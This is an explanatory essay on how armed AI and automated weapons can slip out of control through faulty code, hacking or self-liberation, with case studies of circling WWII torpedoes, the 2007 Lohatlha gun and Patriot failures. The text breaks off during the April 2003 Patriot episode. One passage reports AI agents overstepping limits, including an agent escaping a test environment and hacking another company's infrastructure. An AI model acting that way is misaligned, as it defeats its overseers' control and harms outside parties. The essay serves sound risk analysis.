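# The "bug apocalypse": how armed AI systems could escape control through faulty code, hacking or self-liberation, and how engineers try to prevent it

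## What the "bug apocalypse" is and why it might happen

The "bug apocalypse" is a hypothetical disaster in which armed AI systems escape their owners' control and attack people their owners never meant to attack. The name comes from the philosopher Michael LaBossiere's *Sci-Fi AI*, an essay about robot rebellions published on Florida A&M University's website. He has published more than one version of the essay, and not all of them contain the phrase.

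LaBossiere starts with ordinary military competition. A robot aircraft needs no cockpit, so it can carry more fuel or weapons. Warships give most of their space to their crews, and a robotic warship could fill much of that space with weapons. Nerve gas and germs don't harm machines. Once one state fields such weapons, the others must follow or fall behind. LaBossiere sees two kinds of doomsday. In one, the weapons stay under their owners' control and people use them on other people. In the other, the AI systems get out of control because they free themselves, because someone hacks them and turns them against their owners (which he thinks more likely), or because of "some bad code". The term "bug apocalypse" seems to cover all three causes, since LaBossiere contrasts it with the doomsday of obedient weapons, though it comes directly after the mention of bad code and could be read as meaning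 software errors alone.

LaBossiere thinks a robot rebellion is very unlikely. He ranks it far below nuclear war, environmental collapse and social collapse, and compares worrying about it to worrying about death by alligator in Maine. In another essay, *Alternative AI Doomsday*, he also ranks it below a more mundane catastrophe, in which a corporate AI called Crassus maximises shareholder returns and kills people by denying them medical cover and weakening safety regulation. He is also suspicious of the AI industry's own warnings. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) suggests that established companies benefit from talk of extinction because the regulation it invites would keep new competitors out.

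LaBossiere's ranking covers only rebellion, though. A weapon with a faulty targeting program is not rebelling, and neither is one that an enemy has taken control of, so the alligator comparison is little help in judging either danger.

His remedy is to leave robots unarmed, though he acknowledges that the competition that makes armed robots attractive also makes them hard to do without. States have managed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to some degree, but he expects less pressure to restrict robot tanks because they are still tanks. In the gloomier *Alternative AI Doomsday*, he takes the partnership between OpenAI and the arms company Anduril, which began with defence against drones, as a sign that AI will spread through weapons of every kind wherever it seems to offer an advantage. If he is right, the practical question is whether armies can control such weapons.

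### Routes out of control, and degrees of control

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Loss of control means that a weapon acts against its owner's intentions and the owner cannot stop it in time. If a gun starts firing at the wrong target and its crew stops it by cutting the power, the gun has malfunctioned but the crew has kept control.

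LaBossiere lists three routes to that state. The first is faulty code, an error in software, data or specification that makes the weapon do the wrong thing. This can happen without an enemy, and in even a simple device. The second is takeover, in which an adversary steers, disables or commands someone else's weapon. It requires a capable opponent and a way in. The third is self-liberation, in which the AI system itself acts to avoid shutdown, oversight or limits set by its owner. It requires a system that can recognise a limit and work around it. Because these requirements are so different, evidence that one route happens is poor evidence for the others. None of them amounts to an apocalypse unless it affects a great many weapons.

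How much a person can do about a weapon's failure depends on the operator's role. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written by the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the standard terms for these roles. With a human "in the loop", which Scharre calls semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops and waits for approval before each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine operates by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. Scharre compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns whether it worked only after coming home.

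These categories describe what an operator can do in principle, but may not be able to do in practice. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic. The car has a steering wheel and a brake, but a driver who is not paying attention has only "the illusion of control". Similarly, he argues that having a human in the loop to approve actions is a safeguard only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision.

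That proviso has become more pressing. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, described AI as already directing weapons with minimal human oversight. Minimal oversight is still some oversight, however, and a system that presents targets to a hurried officer may still be formally classed as semi-autonomous.

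### Why one error could become many

Scharre's central idea is damage potential, which is the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure lasts. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre treats the probability of failure separately. He is willing to assume that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions, and even that it fails less often than a weapon under human control, but he worries about the times when it does fail.

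To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two exist today. HARM is a missile that a crew launches at a known or likely radar. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over a wide area, searches for radar signals and dives into the source. The other two are hypothetical drones that could hunt radars with missiles and then fly home, only one of which would need permission for each strike. He then supposes that all four have the same targeting flaw, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

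| Weapon | Who chooses the specific target | Time in the air | Likely extent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than two and a half hours | One wrong target per Harpy, anywhere in a wide area; operators may be unable to recall those already flying |
| Drone that asks permission | A person, for each strike | Hours | One stray missile, after which the operator can refuse further strikes |
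| Drone that does not ask | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until the missiles run out |

The same flaw has different consequences in each row. Scharre grants that a human operator may not prevent the first mistake, since nobody may yet know that the system is failing, but the operator can help stop the second. A person who has just hit the wrong target can usually see that something is wrong and hold fire, whereas a drone with a faulty program would treat the next target the same way as the last. Even a weapon that never fires could be a problem if it stopped responding to commands. Scharre likens it to a mad guard dog and notes that its presence could amount to accidentally mining a large area.

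A software flaw can also affect a whole fleet at once. Scharre observes that people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way, but identical machines can, because a flaw in one copy of the software is probably in all of them. In a real case he cites, in which no weapon was fired, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific and all of their onboard computers shut down. Testing had not caught the problem, even though everyone knew where the date line was.

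In an autonomous force, a shared failure could produce what Scharre calls mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side. How many weapons fail together depends on how much they have in common. Scharre probably overstates the contrast between machines and people a little, since soldiers also share orders, training and bad intelligence, and whole units have acted on the same false report. But each soldier still has a chance to notice that the report is false. The argument applies to takeover as well as faulty code, because an attacker who finds a way into one weapon has probably found a way into every weapon of that type.

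Engineers are unlikely to remove every error beforehand. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, add a further problem. In one experiment that Scharre describes, image-recognition networks were shown pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, and identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. No human would make these mistakes, which makes it hard for an operator to predict the next one.

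### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre borrows his answer from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads from one part to the next too fast for people to intervene. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if every part is reasonably good, and not because they are frequent.

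The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Pressure kept rising, so a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators faced some 2,000 alarms and could not tell which instruments were right. They took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and made some mistakes in the meantime. Scharre declines to call those mistakes human error, because the operators could not have known better.

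At Three Mile Island, several automatic safety devices worked and the people in the control room reacted quickly, but they could not tell what was happening. A supervisor with the power to stop a weapon may be in the same position. In war, unlike at the plant, an opponent is also looking for the combination of inputs that will make the system fail.

A rival, more hopeful school of thought holds that a good organisation can manage danger even when its systems are complex. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. Their cases included air traffic control and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets close to fuel and bombs. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly,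 duplicate their checks and encourage people to report their own mistakes. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the optimists would have predicted and sided, on the whole, with Perrow. An optimist can reply that none of them ended in an accidental nuclear war. The dispute is hard to resolve because the two sides disagree about whether that record reflects skill or luck.

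An aircraft carrier is reliable largely because people notice when something is odd and have the authority to stop operations. A weapon with no human in or on the loop has nobody to do this after launch. Organisations can still be careful beforehand. Scharre notes that NASA needed whole teams of engineers to reduce the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero. But the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and he considers the method unworkable for systems with millions. He concludes that testing and training reduce the risk without removing it, and that militaries should combine people and machines wherever they can.

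### The sceptical reply

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, published a different assessment by Lawrence Lewis two years later. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) argued that the dangers people most often fear from military AI pose little real risk, because those fears are based on misjudging the technology or ignoring how armed forces use it. He worried that the debate was about the wrong dangers. He recalled that BP's chief executive had made employees put lids on their coffee cups when walking, as a safety measure, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

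Lewis's main point is that pulling the trigger is the last step in a long process. The commander's stated intent, the planning, the rules of engagement and the approval of targets all come first. Legal review, testing and acquisition happen even earlier, and an average American programme takes 91 months to go from analysis of the requirement to first availability. In that sense, he writes, "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". As evidence that process can reduce harm, he cites Afghanistan, where the international force under General Stanley McChrystal changed its guidance, placed snipers in advance so that it would need fewer bombs, and spent more effort learning what normal daily life looked like in an area. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, which Lewis attributes to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

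This is a good argument, and it weakens Scharre's. Commanders can partly choose how much damage a weapon could do. They can send it out for one hour instead of ten, with two missiles instead of eight, over a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping. But the Afghan evidence concerns forces made up of people, who could still change their minds on the spot. And states can use a seven-year acquisition process as a filter when they are not in a hurry, but they will be in a hurry if LaBossiere is right about competition.

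Lewis and Scharre also agree more than their tones suggest. Lewis counts attacks on civilians and on friendly forces among the "serious and immediate" risks of military AI. He worries about weapons that operate without communications, about having no operator to override a bad decision, and about systems that keep learning after their tests, so that the weapon in the field is not quite the one that passed. But he rejects the idea that military AI will cause an apocalypse, and especially the idea that it will rebel.

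This part of his report has aged. Lewis divided AI into narrow systems, which perform one specific task, and general ones, which can reason across many. He wrote that all existing applications were narrow and that general AI was still science fiction, and he quoted one researcher's estimate that it might be possible in 50 to 250 years. He also relied on a Stanford panel's 2016 statement that nobody had developed a machine with lasting goals and intent of its own, or was likely to soon. He reasoned that weapons would remain tools because they would have no will.

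General-purpose models now do many kinds of work, often as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some have ignored the limits on those tasks. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment and hacked the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counted three such incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Expectations within the armed forces have also changed. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps's university press, puts the arrival of general AI within the next decade, if not sooner.

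None of those incidents involved a weapon, and breaking a rule during an assigned task doesn't show that an agent has lasting goals of its own. So part of Lewis's premise may still hold. But he can no longer dismiss self-liberation by saying that AI systems are too narrow to attempt it. His premise matters little for faulty code and hacking, since neither ever depended on general AI. A Harpy, for example, could destroy a friendly radar after mistaking it for an enemy one, without having any goals of its own.

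## Circling torpedoes and the Lohatlha gun: weapons that struck their own side

A weapon can hit its own side even if it has no computer. In 1944 two American submarines, Tullibee and Tang, sank after their own torpedoes circled back and hit them. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at a South African training ground swung away from its targets and killed nine soldiers, and some early reports blamed its software. Nobody had hacked any of these weapons, and none of them was choosing its own targets at the time. Each accident was still a loss of control, because nobody could stop the weapon in time. LaBossiere's three routes don't obviously include the failure of a mechanical part.

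### How a torpedo comes back

Most torpedoes of the Second World War could not detect their targets. The crew worked out where the target would be, set a course on the torpedo and fired, and machinery in the torpedo's tail held it to that course. The U.S. Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* (1957) describes this machinery in a common type, the Mark 15. The main component is a gyroscope, a heavy spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing in the same direction however the torpedo turns. A pin holds the wheel in line with the torpedo at firing. Compressed air brings the wheel up to speed in just over half a second, and the pin withdraws. From then on, a linkage repeatedly compares the torpedo's heading with the gyroscope's axis. If the torpedo has drifted off course, the linkage moves a valve, and a small air-powered engine turns the rudders to bring it back.

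This engine always pushes the rudders fully one way or fully the other, so a torpedo that seems to run straight is really weaving slightly from side to side as the engine keeps correcting its course. If the corrections stop, perhaps because the gyro has failed or a rudder has jammed, the torpedo keeps turning the same way and travels in a circle that passes through or near the submarine that fired it.

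Torpedoes could also fail on angled shots. A submarine's tubes point in fixed directions, so crews often set a torpedo to turn onto its course after launch, and some never stopped turning. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019), a popular history article, counts at least thirty documented circular runs by torpedoes from American submarines during the war, two of them fatal. Those submarines fired more than 14,000 torpedoes, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Seven*, so about one in 470 is known to have circled. The true rate may be higher, because circular runs that killed the whole crew could have gone unreported.

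The loss of the submarine Tullibee would have been a mystery without its one survivor. On the night of March 26, 1944, north of the Palau islands in the western Pacific, Tullibee approached a Japanese convoy in squally weather and fired two torpedoes at a transport 3,000 yards away. A minute or two later, a huge explosion threw C. W. Kuykendall, a gunner's mate, from the bridge into the sea. He heard other men shouting for about ten minutes before they fell silent. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee (SS 284)* lists 80 men aboard, of whom 79 died. Kuykendall did not see what hit the submarine, but he concluded that it was one of its own torpedoes because the crew had known the range and bearing of the Japanese escorts.

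The evidence about Tang is much better. On October 24, 1944, in the strait between Formosa (now Taiwan) and China, the submarine had two of its 24 torpedoes left and a crippled transport to sink. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report written after the war, the crew first withdrew to a safe distance and spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. They inspected the gyros and saw that the steering mechanism moved freely. They then went back and fired both torpedoes straight ahead, with neither set to turn. The first ran straight. The second curved sharply to the left as soon as it left the tube, and the men on the bridge could see its glowing wake as it came round through half a circle. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. At the six knots it had been making, the submarine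 would have travelled less than its own length in that time. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 men aboard, of whom nine survived, including the captain, Richard O'Kane.

The explosion destroyed the torpedo, so nobody could examine it to find out which part had failed. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the men on the bridge understood the problem almost immediately, even without knowing its cause, but they had no way to stop the torpedo.

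To protect the submarine, the torpedo had an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action unless an independent condition is met. The warhead could not explode until a small propeller, turned by the water flowing past, had armed it after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. The interlock presumably worked as designed, but it measured how far the torpedo had travelled, while the crew's safety depended on how far away the torpedo was. These distances are roughly the same on a straight course but not on a circular one, and Tang's torpedo had run about 330 yards when it hit, far enough to be armed. The accident resembles faulty code in that the mechanism met its specification, but the specification did not cover a torpedo that turns back.

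### A switch that stops a returning torpedo

A 1907 international rule required torpedoes to become harmless after missing, but a circling torpedo can hit its own submarine long before its run ends. By the time the Navy wrote its report on Tang, its weapons bureau was developing a device against circular runs. According to NavWeaps, a naval history website, the Mark 35, a post-war torpedo that homed in on sound, included such a feature because of the wartime accidents.

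*MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, the military specification for the gyro in the later Mark 37 torpedo, describes one version with electrical contacts that close and shut the torpedo off if it turns 165 to 175 degrees from its firing course in either direction. The men on Tang watched their torpedo turn 180 degrees, so contacts like these would probably have stopped it.

This is a good interlock, mainly because it responds to just one angle. A torpedo heading back the way it came is dangerous to its owner whatever else is in the water, so the interlock doesn't have to distinguish an American submarine from a Japanese transport. Nobody has to remember to switch it on, either. The Mark 35, by contrast, had two safety switches that the crew set by hand. In trials, destroyer crews kept overlooking one of them, so the torpedoes failed to run, and the designers eventually removed that switch.

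An interlock should also be independent of the part whose failure it guards against. The Mark 37's interlock only partly meets this requirement, because its contacts are inside the gyro that steers the torpedo. If a rudder jams, the gyro still points in the right direction and the contacts close. But if the gyro itself fails, the steering and the safeguard could both go wrong, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

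The protection also ends when the Mark 37 begins to search. It withdraws the contacts at that point because a homing torpedo has to turn freely to chase its target. Designers needed other limits for this phase, and the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of wartime homing torpedoes, describes several. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft had a "ceiling switch", which protected friendly ships by disabling homing above a depth of about 40 feet. Torpedoes fired by submerged submarines at surface escorts had a "floor switch" to protect the submarine below. Some later types ran straight for a distance before searching.

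These limits also worked without identifying anything, but they made the weapon less useful, because the ceiling that protected friendly ships also protected an enemy submarine on the surface. Accidents still happened, as when a homing torpedo chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter.

### The gun at Lohatlha

South Africa's accident happened on October 12, 2007, at the army's combat training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), gave parliament the official account four days later in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. An air-defence battery had lined up eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns, 20 metres apart and facing the same way. The guns can shoot at aircraft, but that day the crews were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. Two days earlier, another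 battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each gun in the same exercise without trouble.

The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way left, pointing along the line of other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in less than a second. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

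The gun had two modes. In "electric" mode its barrels could move, and a computer kept them within safety boundaries the crew had set in advance. In manual mode the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrels in position. Lekota said all the guns were in manual mode that day. If he was right, no computer should have been moving the gun when it turned toward the other crews.

The first press reports gave a different impression. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote the next day of a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Within a week, Rich (2007) published a blog post, *When Software Bugs Kill*, based on a Wired report. The Register (2007) asked in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* whether a software glitch was to blame. ITWeb, a South African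 technology news site, reported that the army was looking into a glitch, although the army's spokesman assumed that the problem was mechanical.

Even the official figures changed as people repeated them. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted Lekota as saying that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. That would require a single barrel to fire more than 7,000 rounds a minute, which is not credible for a gun of this kind. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) attributed to Lekota a count of eight shells in two seconds. The exact number is uncertain, but both versions put it far below the hundreds. A memorial page by the South African War Graves Project, *In Memory Of*, still repeats the original story of hundreds of shells and empty magazines.

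### What the inquiry found

A board of inquiry led by Johan Jooste, a retired major general, blamed a mechanical failure. Lekota announced the findings in January 2008. According to a news report by Semono (2008), the break was between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and a lever that selects hand or motor operation. A technical committee of independent engineers and scientists found that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Of the army's 48 guns of this type, ten had sheared pins. Engelbrecht reported that the board and the police had both ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

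The finding suited the army because it pointed towards the manufacturer, but sheared pins on ten guns are hard to dismiss. They also extend Scharre's point about identical machines, which can share a weak pin as easily as a programming error. Yet the evidence suggests that the pin was not the only cause, because there are no reports that the other guns with sheared pins swung round and fired on their neighbours. A broken selector might explain why the gun moved under power when its crew thought it was on manual, though this is a guess. Neither Semono nor Engelbrecht reports why the clamp did not hold the barrels or why the gun fired as it swung.

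The best-known critic of the findings was Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns in the 1990s. Soon after the accident he told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and that it had knocked down the poles and rope set up to restrain it. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned this model was not designed for fully automatic control. Because of an arms embargo, South Africa automated the guns without Oerlikon's help. Young knew the upgrade programme well, but the warning was hearsay, and what he had seen in the 1990s couldn't show what happened to this gun in 2007.

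Young's other objection is stronger. After the findings came out, he told Engelbrecht that he was sure there had been negligence, because the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were not in place. End-stops prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said that these would also have cut off its electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised a similar question in *Release Lohatlha report*, a statement published by Politicsweb. He said the gun had fixed pins to limit its area of fire, and asked what had happened to them. Lekota had promised to publish the investigation's results, but when Groenewald wrote, under a later minister, the report was complete and still not public. The mechanical explanation is the best supported one, but without the report outsiders can't tell whether somebody had left out a basic precaution.

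The Lohatlha case shows the risk of classifying such accidents from early reports. People knew the gun was computerised and blamed its software before any engineer had reported on it. A list of "robot" accidents compiled from the first week's headlines would have counted Lohatlha as a software failure, but the January findings gave a different cause.

The case for end-stops holds whatever caused the accident. As Young put it, "On a firing range you don't want guns to fire through 360 degrees." A strong enough steel stop will hold a gun whether a broken pin, a programming error, a careless operator or a hacker has set it moving. The computerised boundaries could not do this, since they applied only in electric mode and relied on the computer working properly. The board recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling.

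End-stops have the same drawback as the contacts in the Mark 37. An anti-aircraft gun in battle has to follow aircraft across the sky, so its crew would need to widen the arc or remove the stops. But at Lohatlha the targets were on the ground straight ahead, and the nearest crew was 20 metres to the left.

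## The Patriot missile system: a clock error in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

End-stops and shut-off contacts can protect a crew without identifying anything. An air-defence missile system has to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly aircraft in the same sky, and its crew has little time to do so. The US Army's Patriot leaves much of this work to a computer, and it has failed in opposite ways. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which hit an American barracks. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

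### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, eight launchers and communications equipment. Its designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection.

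The radar sends out pulses, which bounce off objects in the sky. The computer uses a series of echoes to work out an object's height, speed and direction, which together make up a track. It then classifies the track by comparing it with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. The battery can also send the object a radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF). The last step is the decision to fire.

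Who makes that decision depends on the mode, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, a battery can't fire until an operator authorises it, which is called having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which leaves the human only "on the loop". The crew can still abort a missile in flight.

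Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that once it is on, operators have few chances to influence the computer's choices. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was less to confuse it. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to approve every step, and crews switched automatic mode on in the 1991 Gulf War.

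### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it also wounded 97 people. Nobody fired a Patriot at the Scud. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base, had been running for more than 100 hours, and an error in its timekeeping had grown so large that it could not track the missile.

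To track a missile, the radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next, sets a window called the range gate around that position, and ignores everything outside it. If the next echo falls inside the window, the computer confirms that the object is a Scud. If the window is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echo it needs to confirm the Scud.

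The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the system started and stored the count as a whole number, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The computer converted this count to seconds by, in effect, multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The digits go on forever, and the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 of them.

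GAO's figures imply that the conversion lost about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth of a second on the clock. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time. GAO's table shows how the error grew:

| Hours running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
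|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The table implies a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for Patriot to track the missile. Army officials told GAO that Patriot loses a Scud once the window has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At that rate, Alpha Battery's window had shifted by about 250%.

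GAO does not explain why the clock error did not cancel out. To predict the next position, the computer needs only the short interval between two times, so an error shared by both would have almost disappeared when one was subtracted from the other. Presumably one part of the program used a more exact time than another.

On February 11, two weeks before the failure, the Army received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews didn't run their systems for that long, but they wrote a correction anyway and released it on February 16. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift in 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset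 the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have been enough to control the error.

The new software was in Saudi Arabia on February 24, according to Army documents quoted in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991). According to GAO, it reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. The Israelis had used portable data recorders to find the problem. American commanders had the same recorders but chose not to attach them because they feared a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down, which would also have reset the clock.

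In this case faulty code kept the weapon from firing, the opposite of a weapon running out of control. Holding fire is the obvious safe state for most weapons, but a missile defence that holds fire leaves the people who depend on it unprotected. The soldiers might have died even if the clock had been correct, since experts still dispute how often Patriots hit Scuds in that war.

The way the error could spread is closer to LaBossiere's scenario, because any battery that ran the same software for more than about 20 hours would have lost track of Scuds in the same way. The flaw was also nearly harmless when Patriot was used as its designers intended, for a few hours in one place against slower targets, but became dangerous when the Army started using the system differently.

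### The Tornado

Twelve years later, a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a friendly aircraft. In the early hours of March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry's findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

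The Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon like HARM that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Scharre's *Army of None* describes the officer who decided to fire as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

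The inquiry found that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was much too broad. It was based on missiles from around the world, when it could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted the description.

The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the Patriot battery had not loaded.

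The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off, not that the computer fired by itself. According to Scharre, Patriot was in its semi-autonomous mode, and a person approved the shot.

Scharre counts three independent safeguards that failed together: the automatic classification, IFF and the human operator. The British findings suggest that the safeguards were less independent and that the accident was close to a common-mode failure. The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a fault in the Tornado helped cause the false classification. The crew then relied on that classification. The missing communications equipment left them without a wider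 picture of the airspace and may also be why they lacked the unencrypted codes.

The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a real missile. Some of the inquiry's remedies dealt with the aircraft. The Royal Air Force's Strike Command wanted every aircrew to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

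### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, came to similar conclusions. It judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage. But the board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared information poorly, so a battery could be "very much alone".

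Its third criticism concerned Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic, and the Army's training, which taught operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, in which most of the fast objects heading for a battery are missiles. But in Iraq, the nine missiles came during a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

If Patriot had detected every real missile and mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced nine true alarms and 41 false ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. The real error rate was evidently much lower, or there would have been more shootdowns. But software that deserves trust in one war may not deserve it in another, even if its code hasn't changed. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software,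 displays and training.

The Tornado is also a counterexample to the common assumption that autonomous weapons would be safe in orderly airspace. It was following the published speed and height procedures for its return to base, but whoever designed the airspace had not taken the Patriot batteries into account. Ray Ramos, a former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) against removing people from lethal decisions in ground combat, where he once authorised fire on the wrong position and two Rangers were wounded. But he allows that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", because he considers the sky uncluttered and predictable.

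### A second look that failed

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

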